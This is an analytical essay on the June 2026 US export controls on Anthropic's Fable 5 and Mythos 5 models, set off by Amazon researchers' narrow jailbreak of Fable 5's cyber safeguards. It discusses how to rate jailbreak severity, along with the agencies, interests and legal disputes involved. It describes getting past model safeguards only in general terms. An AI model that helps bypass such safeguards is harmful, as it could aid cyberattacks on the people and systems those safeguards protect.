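Chinese regulators depended on ByteDance's staff to explain ByteDance's own algorithms, whereas in June 2026 American officials relied on one company for technical advice about another company's product. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive told the treasury secretary that Amazon's researchers had got past safeguards on Fable 5, an AI model Anthropic had released two days earlier. The next day the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. The US government had never before explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. It lifted the controls on 30 June.

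### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before the restrictions, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cyber security. He had nearly signed a very similar one in May, but the White House abruptly postponed the signing after inviting AI executives to it, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a powerful new model before its developer shared it with trusted partners, while some industry officials wanted 14 days. The signed order allows up to 30, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

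*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gives the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to design a voluntary scheme. Developers could ask the government whether a model was a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose hacking ability passed a certain threshold. They could then give the government early access to it and work with officials to choose the first trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects secret government networks, would use classified tests to decide which models were covered. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing.

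The government's civilian AI testers got a small role. The three departments must consult the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST, when they design the scheme, but the NSA's director does not have to consult either official about a particular model. The order does not mention CAISI, the testing centre inside NIST. According to *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, officials had reportedly pushed for traditional national security agencies to take charge. The NSA is an obvious choice to judge hacking ability, but the dispute over Fable 5 was about safeguards, and CAISI presumably had more experience with those on commercial models.

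The departments had until 1 August to design the voluntary scheme, which did not yet exist when Anthropic released Fable 5, so the company could hardly have followed it. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that officials later complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the order. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026), a law firm analysis, reports that Anthropic gave the government a preview of the model shortly after Trump signed the order and worked with officials to reduce the risks.

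### Suspicions about foreign access to Mythos

The administration was already worried about who could use Anthropic's models. In April the company had offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which could use it to find and fix flaws in their own software. According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), the programme started with 12 American companies and added about 40 more in consultation with security agencies. Anthropic then gave the government a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them overseas, and the administration approved it.

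Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan summarise. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. Other reports named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm when the government asked.

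The White House says it first threatened Anthropic with export controls over this episode, a couple of weeks before the June order. The Post also reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency controls before Anthropic released Fable 5. Some officials therefore wanted to restrict Anthropic's models before Amazon reported any weakness in Fable 5.

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June with safeguards meant to stop it from helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 is a version of the same model without the strict safeguards on hacking and biology, and Anthropic offered it only to a few trusted organisations.

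### From Amazon's researchers to the commerce secretary

Amazon's researchers found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards and obtained information that someone could use in a cyberattack. They promptly told Anthropic.

On Thursday 11 June, Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, was on a call with White House officials about another matter. Herrera and Nolan report that he mentioned the weakness and that the officials encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary. Bessent was leading the administration's response to Mythos, largely because AI-powered attacks could threaten the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent that day.

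Politico's account of 13 June differs on one point. According to the summary in Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, the administration had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, which would make Amazon an outside adviser. If Jassy instead raised the subject unprompted, the government learned of the weakness partly by luck. Both accounts could be true, because officials may have made a general request before Jassy brought up the weakness on the phone.

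Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies, which it does not name, called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* reports that the White House also asked the NSA to check Amazon's finding, and that the NSA concluded that users could remove the safeguards. Officials therefore had other sources, although the influence of one executive's warning recalls Lindemann's influence over Churchill.

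| When | Who handled the finding | Background | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 11 June | Amazon's researchers | Technical staff testing Fable 5 | Found the weakness and told Anthropic |
| 11 June | Andy Jassy | Amazon's chief executive, formerly head of its cloud business | Told White House officials and Bessent |
| 11–12 June | Scott Bessent | Former hedge fund manager | Discussed it with other senior officials |
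| 12 June | Susie Wiles, White House chief of staff | Political campaign manager | Met Bessent and Cairncross to decide on a response |
| 12 June | Sean Cairncross, national cyber director | Lawyer and former Republican Party official | Joined the meeting and the calls to Anthropic |
| Before the order | NSA | Intelligence agency | Checked whether users could remove the safeguards |
| 12 June | Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary | Former chief executive of a financial firm | Sent Anthropic the order |

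None of the four senior officials in the table had a technical background. All were political appointees with easy access to the president, so the warning moved very fast.

On Friday officials tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined three calls with them. The two sides disagree about how much warning the company got. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, and did not explain the threat. Administration officials said they had been asking for hours, starting early that day. The company received Lutnick's letter at 5.21 p.m., nearly three hours after the 90 minutes would have run out. Even on Anthropic's account, then, the two sides had hours to argue, though not enough time for much testing. By about 10 p.m. nobody could use Fable 5.

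Jassy had stressed to Bessent that he was concerned about the hacking abilities of all companies' frontier models, but the order covered only Anthropic's. An official told Axios that no other model had reached the standard set by Mythos. Officials may have considered Jassy's wider concern and rejected it, but Herrera and Nolan do not mention them discussing it.

### General and narrow weaknesses

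A jailbreak is a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic accepted that Amazon had found a weakness but insisted that it was narrow, not "universal". *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, defines a universal jailbreak as one that works for many different forbidden requests, even on unrelated subjects. A non-universal jailbreak works for only one or a few.

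Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) defines a jailbreak as universal if it unlocks a wide range of cyber capabilities. A method that got a model to help with every kind of cyberattack but not with biological weapons would meet this definition, but CNAS would rate it below one that worked for both.

Breadth alone does not show how dangerous a weakness is. Suppose a model refuses 1,000 dangerous requests. One method gets answers to 900 of them, but all the answers are in textbooks. Another gets only one answer, but it is a working attack on hospital computers. The narrow method is worse. CNAS therefore proposes judging a weakness by four measures, which the table applies to the claims about Fable 5.

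| Measure | Question | Administration's view | Anthropic's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universality | How many kinds of forbidden request does it work for? | It opened the full hacking abilities of Mythos | It is narrow |
| Depth | Does it work for one reply, a conversation or a long task? | Unknown | Unknown |
| Unlocks | How dangerous is the result? | A threat to national security | A few minor flaws that other public models can also find |
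| Diffusion | How many people could repeat it? | Amazon and five other companies found it | It is relatively simple |

Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports the administration's claims about universality and the five other companies. Anthropic's argument about the method's simplicity could count against it, since more people can repeat a simple method. The argument helps the company only if the results are harmless or easy to get elsewhere.

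The NSA's conclusion does not settle the dispute, because officials also needed to know how much an attacker would gain by jailbreaking Fable 5 instead of using another model. The company and the agency could agree that users could get past the safeguards, since Anthropic had said when it released Fable 5 that narrow jailbreaks affect every safeguard in the industry and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually. Anthropic said it had checked and found that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do what the report described. The government has not published its own comparison.

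The public evidence favors Anthropic's argument about Amazon's finding. But the report is unpublished, and a more skilled team might have found something worse than one narrow weakness.

The finding also cannot explain why Lutnick restricted Mythos 5, which lacked the strict safeguards that Amazon had got past and was available only to selected organisations. The suspicion of foreign access is a better explanation. The order seems to have combined two concerns, and Jassy's warning probably determined its timing and the decision to include Fable 5.

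### The administration's reasons

Lutnick's letter was mainly about foreign spies. Officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Semafor reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, though it did not know which group or how. An Anthropic spokesperson said that officials had never raised Chinese access with the company, according to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model*. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier dispute over the telecommunications firm, unless the spokesperson meant only the talks about Fable 5.

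Officials also thought the company was refusing to act. David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, wrote that Amodei had called the jailbreak minor and declined to fix it. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that there would have been no order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused. The two accounts may describe the same calls, since Amodei was arguing that there was little to fix. His argument did not persuade officials because they felt Amazon's findings were proof enough, according to Politico's account as summarised in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

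Anthropic's own warnings strengthened the government's case. The company had said that models like Mythos were too dangerous for general release, and Fable 5 was such a model with safeguards added. The Center for AI Safety argued that Fable 5 could pose the danger Anthropic had described if people could easily get past those safeguards. Anthropic could reply that narrow weaknesses do not give users the model's full capabilities. Still, officials who had believed Anthropic's first warning had a reason to take Amazon's seriously.

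TechSpot, citing The Economist, reported another alarming story that was circulating that week. Senator Mark Warner said that General Joshua Rudd, the NSA's director, had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. The commentary *The Once and Future Fable 4* says that this happened in an exercise to test defences, and that people, including some in government, misunderstood it. The exercise still suggests that Mythos is a powerful hacking tool, but it doesn't show how easily users could get past Fable 5's safeguards. It is not known whether Rudd's remark influenced the order.

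### The objections

Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. She thought the model had helped defenders find weaknesses in software, as Anthropic intended. Anthropic chose her as a reader, but she said it was not paying her, according to an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026).

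Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, also sided with Anthropic after reviewing the research, according to TechSpot. He led an open letter asking for an end to the restrictions, according to Tech Brew's *A not-so-fabled hitch*. More than 80 security executives and experts signed it, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, Reuters reported. They argued that other available models, including the Chinese model Kimi 2.7, had similar abilities, according to Keeping Pace News' *Lessons Being Learned with Fable*. If so, the order took a useful tool from defenders and did little to stop attackers. Most signatories probably had not read Amazon's report, so the letter is better evidence about the value of such models to defenders than about this particular weakness.

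Lawyers doubted that export law covered the case. Export controls usually apply to goods and technology that leave the country, though officials also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. People who use Fable 5 over the internet never receive the model itself, and experts told Reuters that export rules do not cover remote access. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter: a 2018 law on emerging technologies essential to national security and an existing export regulation. The Commerce Department had never before used its power under the 2018 law. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

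The procedure also drew criticism. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market R Street Institute, calls the export order the compulsory approval system that Trump's executive order had ruled out. According to Egan's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the government had not published the export order. Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent legal process based on technical facts.

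### Who had an interest

Nearly everyone who gave an opinion on the weakness had something to gain or lose.

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so its warning is more credible because it could have cost Amazon money. But Amazon also competes with Anthropic, and it sells cloud services to many organisations that a cyberattack might damage. Anthropic had a strong reason to call the problem narrow, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public after investors valued it at $965 billion. The five other companies are harder to assess because nobody has named them. Their calls deserve more scepticism if they were Anthropic's rivals than if they were its customers.

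Sacks, a venture capitalist, had accused Anthropic of using fear to get favourable regulation. He denied that the company's quarrel with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons had influenced the order. The White House official who told Axios that the Pentagon dispute was unrelated also complained that Anthropic had communicated badly in both cases. Officials may have judged the risk honestly but given a company they distrusted less time to answer.

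The NSA also had an interest. The Financial Times reported that it was using Mythos for cyberattacks, which would give its staff direct knowledge of the model but also a reason to keep others from using it. The press coverage had a possible conflict of interest too. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* points out that Amazon's executive chairman, Jeff Bezos, owns the Washington Post, which reported the government's earlier complaints about Anthropic. The Post disclosed his ownership in its story.

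### Which specialists the government consulted

Anthropic says that before Fable 5's release, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own staff together spent thousands of hours trying to get past the model's safeguards. It does not say how many of those hours were the government's, or which American agency took part. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government several times about the release and that nobody objected. Another Axios report goes further, saying the company received explicit approval. Both accounts come from Anthropic's side.

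In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers examined both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This does not contradict the NSA, because strong safeguards can still have a gap. If CAISI reached this view before 12 June, Lutnick's own department had advice that could have reassured him. If it examined the original safeguards only during the later talks, he could not have used the results.

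The public knows CAISI's opinion only through the company whose model it tested. The centre, which had already replaced a director that spring, was no longer allowed to publish its evaluations, so the lack of a published evaluation of Fable 5 doesn't show that it had no role. Published accounts give it at most a minor role in the decision, but journalists may have missed private advice. The NSA's analysis is also secret, so outsiders do not know how long it took or whether the agency compared Fable 5 with other models.

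There is better evidence that officials acted before a full technical discussion. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, drawing on Politico, lists the people on the calls with Amodei. Besides Bessent, Cairncross and Lutnick, they included Jeffrey Kessler, the trade lawyer in charge of export controls, and three White House aides. Nobody on the list came from CAISI or the NSA, though the list may be incomplete. Anthropic says the government gave it only verbal evidence of the weakness. The company's senior technical staff did not reach Washington until the weekend, after the order, and officials only then arranged meetings with the CIA and with Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser.

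Specialists examined the finding, but the officials who signed the order apparently did not wait for them to test it with Anthropic and on other models, which would probably take more than a day. The government could have asked for a pause during the testing. Officials say they did ask Anthropic to withdraw the model before the order, but a company is more likely to agree to a pause if it knows what the testers are looking for and when they will finish.

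### How the restrictions ended

The first talks in Washington reached an impasse. Officials reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts consider impossible with current methods. By 18 June, according to Politico, the two sides were working on a way to judge the severity of future jailbreaks.

On 26 June Lutnick eased the limits on Mythos 5. His letter, quoted in Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), let a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use the model without an export licence. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, according to Bove (2026). Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests.

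Anthropic added a filter that it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The company says any information that still gets through would not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Officials accepted these better but still imperfect safeguards. If they had asked for this improvement on 12 June, Anthropic might have agreed to it without withdrawing the model, although Sacks says the company refused to fix the problem.

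### Later releases

The government next intervened before a release rather than after one. In late June, at the government's request, OpenAI first offered its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. According to Mayer Brown, OpenAI called this a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for future releases. In September the White House extended this control to foreign testers by asking companies to withhold new models from Britain's institute.

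The review is still formally voluntary, but developers now know that the government can restrict a model within a day, and an official told Axios that any model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the administration. HSF Kramer asks how voluntary such a review can be. A company that declines it risks an export order, and cooperating doesn't guarantee that a company will avoid one, since Anthropic had previewed Fable 5 for the government before the order.

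The executive order's other main result was Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that the White House (2026) announced in July. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can report flaws to it. Its staff check the reports, avoid scanning the same software twice and decide which repairs are most urgent. It is part of the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, and was already running when officials announced it, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Gold Eagle may help defenders fix the flaws that models like Mythos find.

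Gold Eagle's stated job does not include judging weaknesses in AI models' safeguards. CNAS recommended that CAISI and the NSA judge them together by repeating each reported attack, trying it on other companies' models and rating its severity before officials choose a response. Under that procedure, Bessent could have passed Jassy's warning to people who could test Anthropic's claim that GPT-5.5 could do the same thing. The executive order instead set up classified tests of models' hacking abilities, so outsiders may not learn why the government asks a company to delay its next release.
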